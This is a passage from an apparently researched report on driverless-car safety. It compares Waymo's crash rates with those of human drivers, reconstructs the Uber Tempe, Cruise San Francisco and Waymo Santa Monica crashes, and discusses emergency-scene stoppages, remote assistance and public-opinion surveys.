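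To test how much this could matter, we can deliberately favour human drivers by removing all their crashes on roads where the speed limit is above 45 mph or unknown, while keeping all their miles. The human rate then falls from 4.06 to 2.31, and Waymo's is still 45 per cent lower. Slow streets are also not necessarily easier per mile, because they have more junctions, parked cars and pedestrians. The objection is stronger against extending the results to rural highways or snowy cities.

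A better objection to the injury figures is that Waymo's cars were empty in 31 of their 64 crashes, which left fewer people to hurt. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless ones and 66 per cent of the human-driven ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44 per cent. Jang therefore estimated that empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the difference in how often a crash caused an injury.

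This does not affect the IIHS figure of 68 per cent, which includes crashes in which nobody was hurt. Waymo also points out that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were 82 per cent less common than with human drivers, the same reduction as for injury crashes.

A third complaint is that the human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, whom any competent machine should beat. Waymo replies that the benchmark measures the effect of adding its cars to existing traffic, and that nobody has good local figures for how many miles sober drivers travel. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare the cars either with all drivers or only with sober, alert ones. Britain's draft safety principles would require the second, stricter comparison.

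The SHRP 2 recordings allow a rough estimate for the stricter comparison. If the drivers in the IIHS study were also distracted about half the time, and twice as likely to crash when they were, an undistracted driver's rate would be about two-thirds of the average, or 2.7 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 1.28 is about half that. Drunk drivers account for a small share of the miles, so excluding them as well would be unlikely to lower the human rate to Waymo's.

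Newer cars also crash less than old ones. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles with those for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for injury. But these were liability claims, so they measure Waymo's own mistakes better than its ability to avoid other people's.

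The IIHS researchers acknowledge that their coding of the reports was subjective, but only a large number of errors would reverse the result. They rejected 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes as too minor. Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate only if 139 of those, or 45 per cent, had been serious enough to report. Jang's language model, following a written set of rules, classed 26.8 per cent of crashes as at least possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6 per cent. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its rate would still be about 61 per cent below the human rate.

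### Cruise, Zoox, Tesla and the Chinese fleets

Nearly all of this evidence concerns Waymo, which voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. The federal files also include crashes involving its rivals' vehicles, but crash rates cannot be calculated without mileage, which the Standing General Order does not require companies to report.

Zoox's crash count is hard to interpret without its mileage. Its cars had 10 police-reportable crashes between 2021 and 2024, some possibly with a human supervisor aboard. Their rate would be 5 crashes per million miles, worse than the human average, if they drove 2 million miles in that time, but 0.5 per million, better than Waymo's, if they drove 20 million.

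Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 police-reportable crashes without a driver. IIHS judged the Cruise car to be at least possibly the primary contributor in 22 per cent of them, compared with 16 per cent of Waymo's crashes. Side-on collisions made up 29 per cent of Cruise's crashes and 17 per cent of Waymo's. These differences may partly reflect where the cars drove, since 78 per cent of Cruise's crashes were in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used company mileage reported to a Californian regulator and found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo. Cruise's figures covered only about three-quarters of a million driverless miles, and the crashes included minor ones.

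The IIHS study doesn't cover Tesla's robotaxi service, which opened in Austin in June 2025, after the study period. The order applies only to American roads, so it doesn't cover the fleets that Baidu and Pony AI run in Chinese cities. Waymo's results cannot substitute for data on these companies, whose cars use different sensors and software.

IIHS wants NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and place, separating miles with a human supervisor from those without. It also wants standard descriptions of damage and fewer redactions, because people will not be able to read every crash account as fleets grow.

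Jang partly worked around the missing mileage by comparing the mix of crashes instead of their frequency. Across all companies, in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Without Waymo, the largest operator, the figure was 14, but the confidence interval ran from 0 to 45. This suggests that other companies' cars also rarely run into the vehicle ahead. The comparison cannot show how safe those cars are, because a fleet that crashed ten times as often as Waymo's, with the same mix of crashes, would produce the same figures.

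## Investigations of single crashes and stoppages

Investigators can often reconstruct a driverless car's crash to a fraction of a second, because the car records what its sensors detected and what its software predicted. Crash totals lack this detail. When a company recalls its driving software, it tells NHTSA what went wrong and what it changed. The fix is usually a software update.

People behaved unexpectedly in most of these cases, but their behavior led to harm in different ways. In some crashes, engineers had never allowed for it, and in others the software predicted it wrongly. In one notorious case, much of the harm came from what the car did after the impact. In a few cases, the car could not have avoided the crash however well it drove.

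### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian the design left out

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame.

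| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
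| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along it, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so the object seemed not to be moving.

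According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design of Uber's software "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could have projected Herzberg's path from her measured speed, but only while it classified her as a pedestrian, and it never did.

Herzberg's movement was fairly regular. The NTSB's measurements of the road imply that she covered roughly 30 feet in those 5.6 seconds, a brisk walking pace. Extending a straight line through her successive positions would have predicted the collision.

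At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds she had moved too far for that to work, and only then did the software classify the situation as an emergency. It still did not brake, because Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay to let the software check the hazard or the employee take over. Uber feared that false alarms would otherwise make the car brake hard for no reason.

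After that delay, the car would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The employee, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The one-second delay in braking mattered less than the wrong predictions before it. The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the software registered the emergency. Uber's settings let braking increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph even if it had started braking at once. With the faster increase that Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. A correct prediction four seconds before impact would have let the car slow comfortably and allow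 her to pass.

Uber changed the software so that it included mid-block crossing among a pedestrian's possible goals, kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and no longer imposed the one-second delay. The car could also brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash it could not prevent. Uber turned Volvo's emergency braking back on, which it had disabled because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other.

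Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The new version recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This suggests that the sensors had collected enough information to save Herzberg, but it is weak evidence about other pedestrians because Uber tested the software on a crash it had just been studying.

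The NTSB found that Herzberg had broken Arizona law and that drugs may have impaired her judgement, but her crossing was foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber had used motorised dummies to train operators to handle jaywalkers, but it had not prepared its software to do so.

The NTSB gave the Uber employee's inattention as the probable cause. It listed the company's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The city of Tempe added signs against crossing and replaced a decorative brick path on the central reservation with rocks, because the path had looked like a walkway.

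### Drivers who did something else

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car began turning left across oncoming traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The software predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked hard in the middle of the junction. The other driver instead left the turning lane, went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. Gizmodo reported two injuries.

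Police found the other driver most at fault, and Cruise argued that its software had picked the less dangerous of two options. But the software's prediction that the other car would turn right looks doubtful, because the car's speed suggested that it would not turn, even though its lane suggested that it would. On a corner with a radius of 10 metres, a car can do about 14 mph without cornering hard. To slow from 40 mph to 14 mph at a firm 4 m/s², the driver would have had to start braking 35 metres before the corner. If the car was closer than that and still doing 40 mph, it was probably not going to turn.

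Cruise suspended such turns across its fleet and shrank its operating area. After a software update on 6 July, it gradually brought the turns back. It told NHTSA that the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision.

A Zoox robotaxi made a similar mistake in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. Its software predicted that a car approaching slowly from the side would pull out into the road. The car stopped instead, and the empty robotaxi braked hard but hit it. Zoox recalled the software on 270 vehicles the following month.

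In both crashes, the robotaxi acted on one prediction of what the other driver would do and had no good option left when the driver did something else. A planner that gave more weight to that other possibility might have waited before turning or slowed more before passing.

Software can also mispredict people who are driving well, and stricter policing would not prevent those errors. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (April 2023) covered software in 300 vehicles that could wrongly predict the movement of articulated vehicles, such as buses with a joint in the middle.

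### San Francisco, 2023: a hit-and-run and a wrong response

At 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were side by side at a junction in San Francisco. After their light turned green, a pedestrian started across the far side of the junction against her signal. The Nissan's driver hit her, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and then fled.

Cruise (2024) released a law firm's report on the crash, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the timelines from the report and the analysis in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

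| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 mph | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The robotaxi hits her |
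| +1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops |
| +1.83 | Rising to 7.7 mph | It moves off, dragging her about 20 feet |
| +8.8 | 0 | It stops for good |

The robotaxi accelerated while the pedestrian was in its lane because the software predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman objected that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Oncoming traffic then blocked her, and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The software checked whether her path or the Nissan's would conflict with the robotaxi's, but not whether the Nissan would hit her.

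Exponent and Koopman judged the robotaxi's first impact by different standards. Exponent estimated that a human driver would need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react to someone landing in the lane, but only 0.78 seconds were available. Koopman held the robotaxi to the quicker reactions the industry advertises. He cited Exponent's finding that the robotaxi would have missed the woman if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before impact.

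That finding is correct, but it sets a demanding standard. At 18.4 mph, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs 4.2 metres to stop. She was 6.55 metres ahead, which left less than 0.3 seconds for the software to detect her and the brakes to respond.

Earlier, the robotaxi had a much better chance to avoid hitting her. The Nissan struck her in view of the robotaxi's cameras, 2.1 seconds before she landed in the next lane. If the robotaxi had been braking hard within one second of that collision, it would have stopped more than 10 metres short of where it hit her. Exponent concluded that the crash might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures for speed and distance.

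Cruise employees called it "unrealistic" to expect software to track a pedestrian through such an impact. But the car only needed to slow down when somebody was run over in the next lane, which did not require predicting where she would land.

The dragging had different causes. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was designed to pull over instead of staying put. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error the software did not recognize this as a place to stop. The car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software never identified them. The car stopped again only because her body was making one of its wheels slip. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have investigated before going any further.

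Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered the software on 950 vehicles and stated that, with the update, the robotaxi would have stayed where it was. The update addressed the car's behaviour after an impact but not its failure to anticipate one. NHTSA was separately investigating whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians, based on two crash reports and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

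Cruise's managers concentrated on correcting early news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the whole crash, and did not point out the dragging when they met regulators the next day. They played or tried to play the full video, but poor internet connections probably disrupted it in three of the meetings. The law firm found no proof that they meant to mislead anyone. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

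California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff. A pedestrian crossing against the lights and a hit-and-run driver set off these events, but much of the damage to Cruise came from its own software and managers.

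### Santa Monica, 2026: a child near a school

At about 8.30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. It had just dropped off a passenger outside the school. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a queue of five cars waiting at a stop sign on the other side of the street. The girl got out of the last car, went round its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large Chevrolet. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

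Waymo said in a blog post that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the girl (Santa Monica Next, *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School*, 2026). The company said its model of a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both braked at 8 m/s², the modeled driver would have started braking about a quarter of a second later than the car.

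As in the Chandler comparison, the model starts from the car's existing speed, but a careful human driver might have passed a line of cars outside a school more slowly. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, and 17² − 6² is 253, or just under 16². With the same braking, the Waymo could therefore have stopped completely from 15 mph in the distance it took to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph. On Waymo's figures, driving 2 mph slower might have prevented the collision.

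NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car had exercised appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The agency is also examining whether Waymo's cars keep to speed limits around schools and what this car did after the impact. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026) called it the second recent investigation of Waymo's behaviour near children.

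The speed limit at the spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argued that the car had probably been speeding moments before. The published figures don't establish that. A car leaving the zone at 15 mph could have reached 17 mph in about 7 metres at a gentle 1 m/s², and still had room to brake as the Waymo did. The car's speed record would show whether it had been speeding in the zone.

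The two agencies also describe the scene differently. NHTSA wrote that the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, as Waymo had reported, while NTSB used video from the school and the Waymo car and described a queue of cars. Either way, stopped cars hid her until the last moment, and the setting gave some warning that a child might appear. NTSB's preliminary account, dated 3 March 2026, gives no probable cause, and every aspect of the crash was still under investigation.

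### Crashes a car cannot escape

In Phoenix on 16 November 2026, an oncoming vehicle hit a stationary Waymo. A stationary car can seldom do much to avoid such a collision. If a vehicle crosses the centre line 20 metres away at 20 metres a second (45 mph), a stationary car that immediately accelerates at 3 m/s² would move only 1.5 metres in the second before impact, about a third of its length. It would also need clear space to move into.

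Early judgements that a crash was unavoidable can be wrong, however. The day after Herzberg's death, Tempe's police chief said the crash would have been difficult to avoid with any kind of driver, but her department later called it entirely avoidable. The San Francisco crash also looks unavoidable if the analysis begins when the pedestrian landed in the robotaxi's lane, but not if it begins when the Nissan hit her.

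### Police, emergency crews and closed roads

Driverless cars also cause problems by stopping when no collision is imminent. When the software cannot continue safely, it puts the car into a minimal risk condition, which usually means slowing down, pulling over or stopping, and turning on the hazard lights. The term refers only to a stable stopped state, which Koopman points out need not be the least risky one available.

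*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such stops going wrong. In Austin in 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road near a shooting in which three people died and 14 went to hospital. It blocked an ambulance crew until emergency workers steered it away by hand. San Francisco's transport agency complained in 2023 of repeated unplanned stops that held up buses and trams. In 2022, San Francisco police stopped a driverless car driving at night without headlights on. It moved forward after the officer walked away, then stopped again.

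Other cars failed to stop when they should have. At a 2024 hearing in California, critics described driverless cars that drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires, and one that drove away from police officers during a traffic stop.

A police officer directing traffic poses a different problem from a pedestrian who might step into the road. The software has to recognise that the person has authority, interpret the gesture and work out which vehicle it is meant for. It may then have to break an ordinary rule, for example by driving through a red light.

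Mistakes are likely because most people who raise an arm near a road are not directing traffic. Suppose a fleet passes 10,000 such people in a day, of whom 10 are officers directing its cars. Software that judges 99 per cent of cases correctly would recognise nearly all 10 officers but also mistake about 100 other people for officers. More than nine in ten of the gestures it acted on would be false alarms. Checking for uniforms, flashing lights and cones should reduce false alarms, although a prankster could wear a reflective jacket.

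Stopping to check is therefore a reasonable precaution, but emergency crews may need the car to move at once. Tandon and colleagues want cars that can recognise authority and follow spoken or gestured instructions. They also describe a draft standard, IEEE P3474, for measuring whether people can understand and predict an automated vehicle's behaviour.

The survey shows that these problems exist but does less to explain them. Six of the eleven incidents in its table involve police or emergency crews, though one of those six concerns a delivery robot, not a car. Five of the eleven come from the one Californian hearing. Bad weather stopped several cars in Austin in 2024, and about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco in 2023 without any obvious human provocation. The table also includes the Cruise dragging, although the car did more harm there by moving off than by stopping.

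Crowds and closed roads may similarly leave a car no way out that the ordinary rules allow. A human driver can ask someone what to do, or reverse out when a marshal beckons.

Most of the people involved in these stoppages act deliberately rather than erratically, and officers and firefighters have the right to give drivers orders. Emergencies can happen on any street, so these workers can hardly be kept away from driverless cars. The cars have to respond correctly to them, or emergency crews need a quick way to take control.

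NHTSA began investigating hard braking by Cruise's cars in December 2022. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* acknowledges that unexpected braking may lead a driver following closely to rear-end the car. The car's cautious braking and the other driver's tailgating both contribute to such a crash.

### Remote assistance

When the software can't determine how to proceed, the car can request help from a remote worker. In this arrangement, called remote assistance, the worker sends information or advice, such as confirming that a lane is closed or suggesting a way round a parked lorry, while the software keeps control of the car. Because the worker does not steer or brake, a poor connection delays the advice but doesn't leave the car without a driver.

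Remote assistance worked as intended after the Santa Monica crash. A Waymo agent in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision. Cruise's remote staff, who were contractors in Arizona, connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman's follow-up, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), argues that waiting for their confirmation would have prevented the dragging entirely. Waiting after every minor knock would block traffic, but a few minutes' delay is justified when there may be a person under the car.

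Remote assistance is poorly suited to emergency scenes. An ambulance driver behind a stopped robotaxi needs it to move immediately, but Tandon and colleagues note that going through a remote centre adds delay and gives emergency workers another task.

Remote assistance can also fail when many cars need help at once. If each of 1,000 cars asks for help once every 50 hours and each request takes two minutes, there are 20 requests an hour, or 40 minutes of work. One person could handle that if the requests were spread out. But if a power cut like San Francisco's in December 2025 made 500 cars ask at once, ten people would need 100 minutes to answer them all. A company can keep more staff on standby, but that raises the cost of each ride. Building cars that need less help is the more lasting solution.

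### What single cases can show about frequency

An investigation can establish that something happened and explain how, but it is a poor guide to how often the same thing will happen again, even when the company supplies a figure.

| Case | Main cause | Evidence on frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Conduct the design never allowed for | One death in about 50,000 trips along the route |
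| Cruise, left turn, 2022 | Conduct wrongly predicted | One crash in 123,560 such turns |
| Zoox, Las Vegas, 2025 | Conduct wrongly predicted | One crash, with no rate |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Poor response after an impact | Cruise's estimate of one serious case per 10 to 100 million miles |
| Waymo, Santa Monica, 2026 | Child hidden until late; the car's caution is under investigation | One crash, with no rate |
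| Waymo, Phoenix, 2026 | Oncoming vehicle hit a stationary car | One crash, with no rate |

Cruise's figure of one crash in 123,560 left turns is imprecise because it rests on a single event. By the usual statistical method, it is compatible with a true rate anywhere between one in 22,000 and one in 4.9 million. A fleet making 1,000 such turns a day would have a crash every few weeks at the higher rate and one every 13 years at the lower rate.

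Cruise estimated the rate of the dragging fault from past driving data and simulations, and the upper limit of its estimate is ten times the lower limit. Even at the lower rate, a fault of that kind would have caused about 3 serious collisions over the 271 million driverless miles that Waymo has reported. At the higher rate, it would have caused about 27. A company that had driven only a few million miles might never have seen one.

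A fleet's earlier crashes may not reveal its worst weakness. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in the 18 months before Herzberg's death. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind. A reader of that list would have worried about other drivers' inattention rather than how the software handled pedestrians.

Investigators also choose cases because someone was hurt or the event was unusual. They do not open an inquiry when a child runs out and the car stops in time, so the files record failures but not how often the cars avoid them. Stoppages are even harder to count, because a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching anything need not appear in the federal crash files.

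## Surveys and ridership: what the public accepts

A driverless car that copes well with erratic drivers can still fail if people refuse to ride in it or voters keep it off their streets. Most Americans tell pollsters they would be uncomfortable in one. Yet passengers took about 1.5 million driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026. A fleet of a few thousand cars can stay busy with a small minority of willing passengers, so high ridership doesn't show that most people accept driverless cars.

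### How many people would ride

In a Pew Research Center survey, 43 per cent of adults said they would be "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car (Bishop, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, 2026). *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026) describes a larger survey from Arizona State University. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), the Marist Poll (2025) and the motoring organisation AAA provide other recent American figures. In Britain, YouGov surveyed Londoners for the Greater London Authority, the city's government, which published the results in *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026).

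| Survey | Date | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, in Bishop | February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 23% at least somewhat comfortable, 71% not |
| Batur and Pendyala | February to March 2026 | 8,567 US adults | Comfort riding alone in one | 25% comfortable |
| YouGov | May 2026 | 1,112 US citizens | Wanting to ride, given the chance | 36% would or already have, 55% would not |
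| Marist Poll | July 2025 | 1,542 US adults | Likelihood of trying a self-driving taxi | 56% unlikely |
| AAA | 2025 | 888 US adults | Fear of riding in a self-driving car | 61% afraid |
| GLA | June 2026 | 1,053 Londoners | Likelihood of using a robotaxi | 29% likely |

Survey results depend a good deal on how the question is worded. More than four in ten Americans told Marist that they were likely to try a self-driving taxi, but when YouGov (2025) asked 1,002 Americans to choose between taxis of equal cost and convenience, 78 per cent picked the one with a human driver and 9 per cent the driverless one. In Britain, the figures were 85 and 6 per cent (YouGov, 2025). People can be curious enough to try a robotaxi once and still usually prefer a human driver.

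US drivers' fear of autonomous vehicles has risen and fallen without a clear trend. AAA found 63 per cent of drivers afraid in 2017 and more than seven in ten in 2019, according to Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* gives 55 per cent for 2022, 68 per cent for 2023 and 66 per cent for 2024. InsideEVs reported a fall to 61 per cent in 2025, but Kelley Blue Book put that survey's margin of error at 4.4 points, so the latest drop may be due to chance.

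Well-known crashes explain only part of this pattern. Fear rose between 2017 and 2019, the period in which Elaine Herzberg died in Tempe. But the jump to 68 per cent came before a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and AAA's next survey after that crash found slightly less fear.

Other survey series also show conflicting trends. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that comfort with robotaxis fell between 2019 and 2025 among licensed drivers who knew something about automation. According to the Miami Herald, Gallup found that the share of Americans who considered driverless cars the safest option fell from 18 per cent in 2018 to 13 per cent in October 2025. But the share who were at least somewhat enthusiastic about the cars rose from 25 per cent in September 2025, according to YouGov's *Driverless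 Cars* (2025), to 32 per cent in May 2026. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of Waymo had worsened during 2026 while more of them considered using it.

In November 2026, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* ranked Britons the most wary, with 73 per cent uneasy.

### Why people object

If human drivers were the public's main worry, people should mention them when asked about the drawbacks of autonomous vehicles. In two surveys that offered lists, American respondents could pick any number of disadvantages of a driverless taxi, and Londoners could pick up to three concerns.

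| Concern | Americans (YouGov) | Londoners (GLA) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | 59% | 39% |
| Job losses | 59% | 25% |
| Unexpected situations | 53% | 48% |
| No human driver, or no human help | 49% | 28% |
| Confusion over liability after a crash | 40% | Not offered |
| Road danger or collisions | Not offered | 41% |

Neither list included the behaviour of other road users. "Unexpected situations" comes closest, but it would cover a flood or a power cut as well as a driver running a red light. It is also worded as a concern about how the car responds. People who worry about drunk drivers hitting a robotaxi had no obvious option to choose.

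The AAA Foundation likewise found that malfunction was the most common concern at every level of automation. Jervis (2026) reported in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* that Britons feared job losses most.

In the University of Southern California's LABarometer survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, only 9 per cent considered driverless taxis safe from accidents, compared with 12 per cent for Uber and Lyft, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers did not ask whether people distrusted Waymo's technology or expected other drivers to react badly to it, and could not tell which from the answers.

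YouGov's American survey gives a better hint because it compares how safe people would feel in cities with and without driverless cars. As drivers, 31 per cent would feel safe with them around and 69 per cent without. As pedestrians, 27 per cent would feel safe with them and 65 per cent without. Most respondents therefore seem to find ordinary traffic acceptable and regard driverless cars as an added danger, whereas engineers complain about erratic humans.

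### People who have ridden, and people who live nearby

People who have ridden in driverless cars are much more comfortable with riding in them than people who have not. In Pew's survey, 40 per cent of riders were very or extremely comfortable with the idea, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala found that 72 per cent of riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 per cent of people who had never ridden in one.

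Pew's figures fit two explanations equally well. Riding in a driverless car may make people more comfortable, or people who are already comfortable may be more likely to ride, since nervous people tend to avoid things that make them nervous. Out of 1,000 adults, about 50 have ridden in a driverless car, and 20 of those are very comfortable. Among the other 950, about 48 are very comfortable. That makes 68 very comfortable people, most of whom have never ridden in one. If riding changed nobody's mind, the same figures would appear as long as very comfortable people were about nine times as likely to ride as everyone else (20 of 68, compared with 30 of the remaining 932).

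Batur and Pendyala also found that 18.1 per cent of people with graduate degrees had ridden in an autonomous vehicle, against 3.1 per cent of those with some college or an associate degree. The highest-income households were nearly four times as likely to have ridden in one as the lowest-income households.

Comparing cities avoids some of this problem, since few people choose where to live based on access to robotaxis. Kothari reports a January 2026 survey of more than 3,000 consumers in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*. In areas that Waymo serves, 52 per cent thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34 per cent elsewhere. But Waymo chooses which cities it serves, and big-city residents were keener anyway in the Marist Poll, where 31 per cent were very likely to try a self-driving taxi, compared with 3 per cent in small towns.

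According to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), net support for autonomous vehicles in San Francisco rose from −7 points in September 2023 to +38 in July 2025, and strong opposition fell from 35 to 16 per cent. GrowSF is a campaign group. Cruise also withdrew its cars soon after the first poll, so residents may have warmed to Waymo or just been glad that Cruise had left. A 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, reported in Mass Transit, is broadly consistent with the shift: 42 per cent called self-driving cars a good thing and 18 per cent reacted negatively.

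That poll followed the power cut that left Waymos stuck at junctions, so residents had seen the cars fail and, on balance, still approved of them. Exposure probably reduces opposition, though by less than the gap between riders and non-riders suggests. A company could measure the effect cheaply by giving free rides to half of a random list of residents and then surveying everyone on the list.

Familiarity with self-driving cars may make people more willing to step in front of them. About one in five people in the Arizona State survey said they would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one. Riders were roughly three times as likely as others to agree, which implies that about half of all riders did. These answers only show what people say they would do, but they fit Millard-Ball's prediction that pedestrians will take advantage of cars they trust to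 stop.

### Who gets the blame

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018; journal version 2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues gave people short stories about a car with two drivers that kills a pedestrian. One driver steers while the other watches and can take over, and either can be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerves into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the second does nothing, so both are at fault.

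When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In a study of 786 people, the fitted scores on a 100-point scale were about 82 for a machine that made a mistake and 86 for a human who did. A driver who had done nothing wrong scored about 20.

When a human and a machine shared control of a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. A second study, of 382 people, also included a fully autonomous car, which received a blame score of 75.6 for hitting a pedestrian. A machine that made the same mistake scored 59.5 when a human was supervising it and 48.5 when it was the backup for a human driver. People did not think the machine was less competent, so perceived competence does not explain why they blamed it less when it shared control.

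The discount helps makers of driver-assistance systems, whose customers sit behind the wheel and can take the blame, but not Level 4 companies, whose vehicles have no human driver to share it.

Later work is less consistent. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Beckers and colleagues, who found that people blame the drivers of partly automated cars even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably avoid. That agrees with Awad's result. But *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, contrasts Awad's finding with that of Franklin and colleagues, who found greater blame for automated drivers in every situation they tested. The mock-juror study concludes that the direction of the difference depends on the comparison.

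None of Awad's stories includes a reckless driver in another car, the case that matters most for robotaxis. If people judge two cars as they judged two drivers in one car, they will mostly blame whoever made the mistake. But a driver who did nothing wrong still received a blame score of 20, and a fleet will be in many such crashes. IIHS judged that Waymo was not the main contributor in 54 of its 64 crashes. At 20 points each, those 54 total 1,080, more than the 820 for the other ten even if Waymo caused every one. Blame doesn't add up like this, but small amounts of undeserved blame could matter for a company whose crashes are mostly other people's fault.

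### How much safer the car must be

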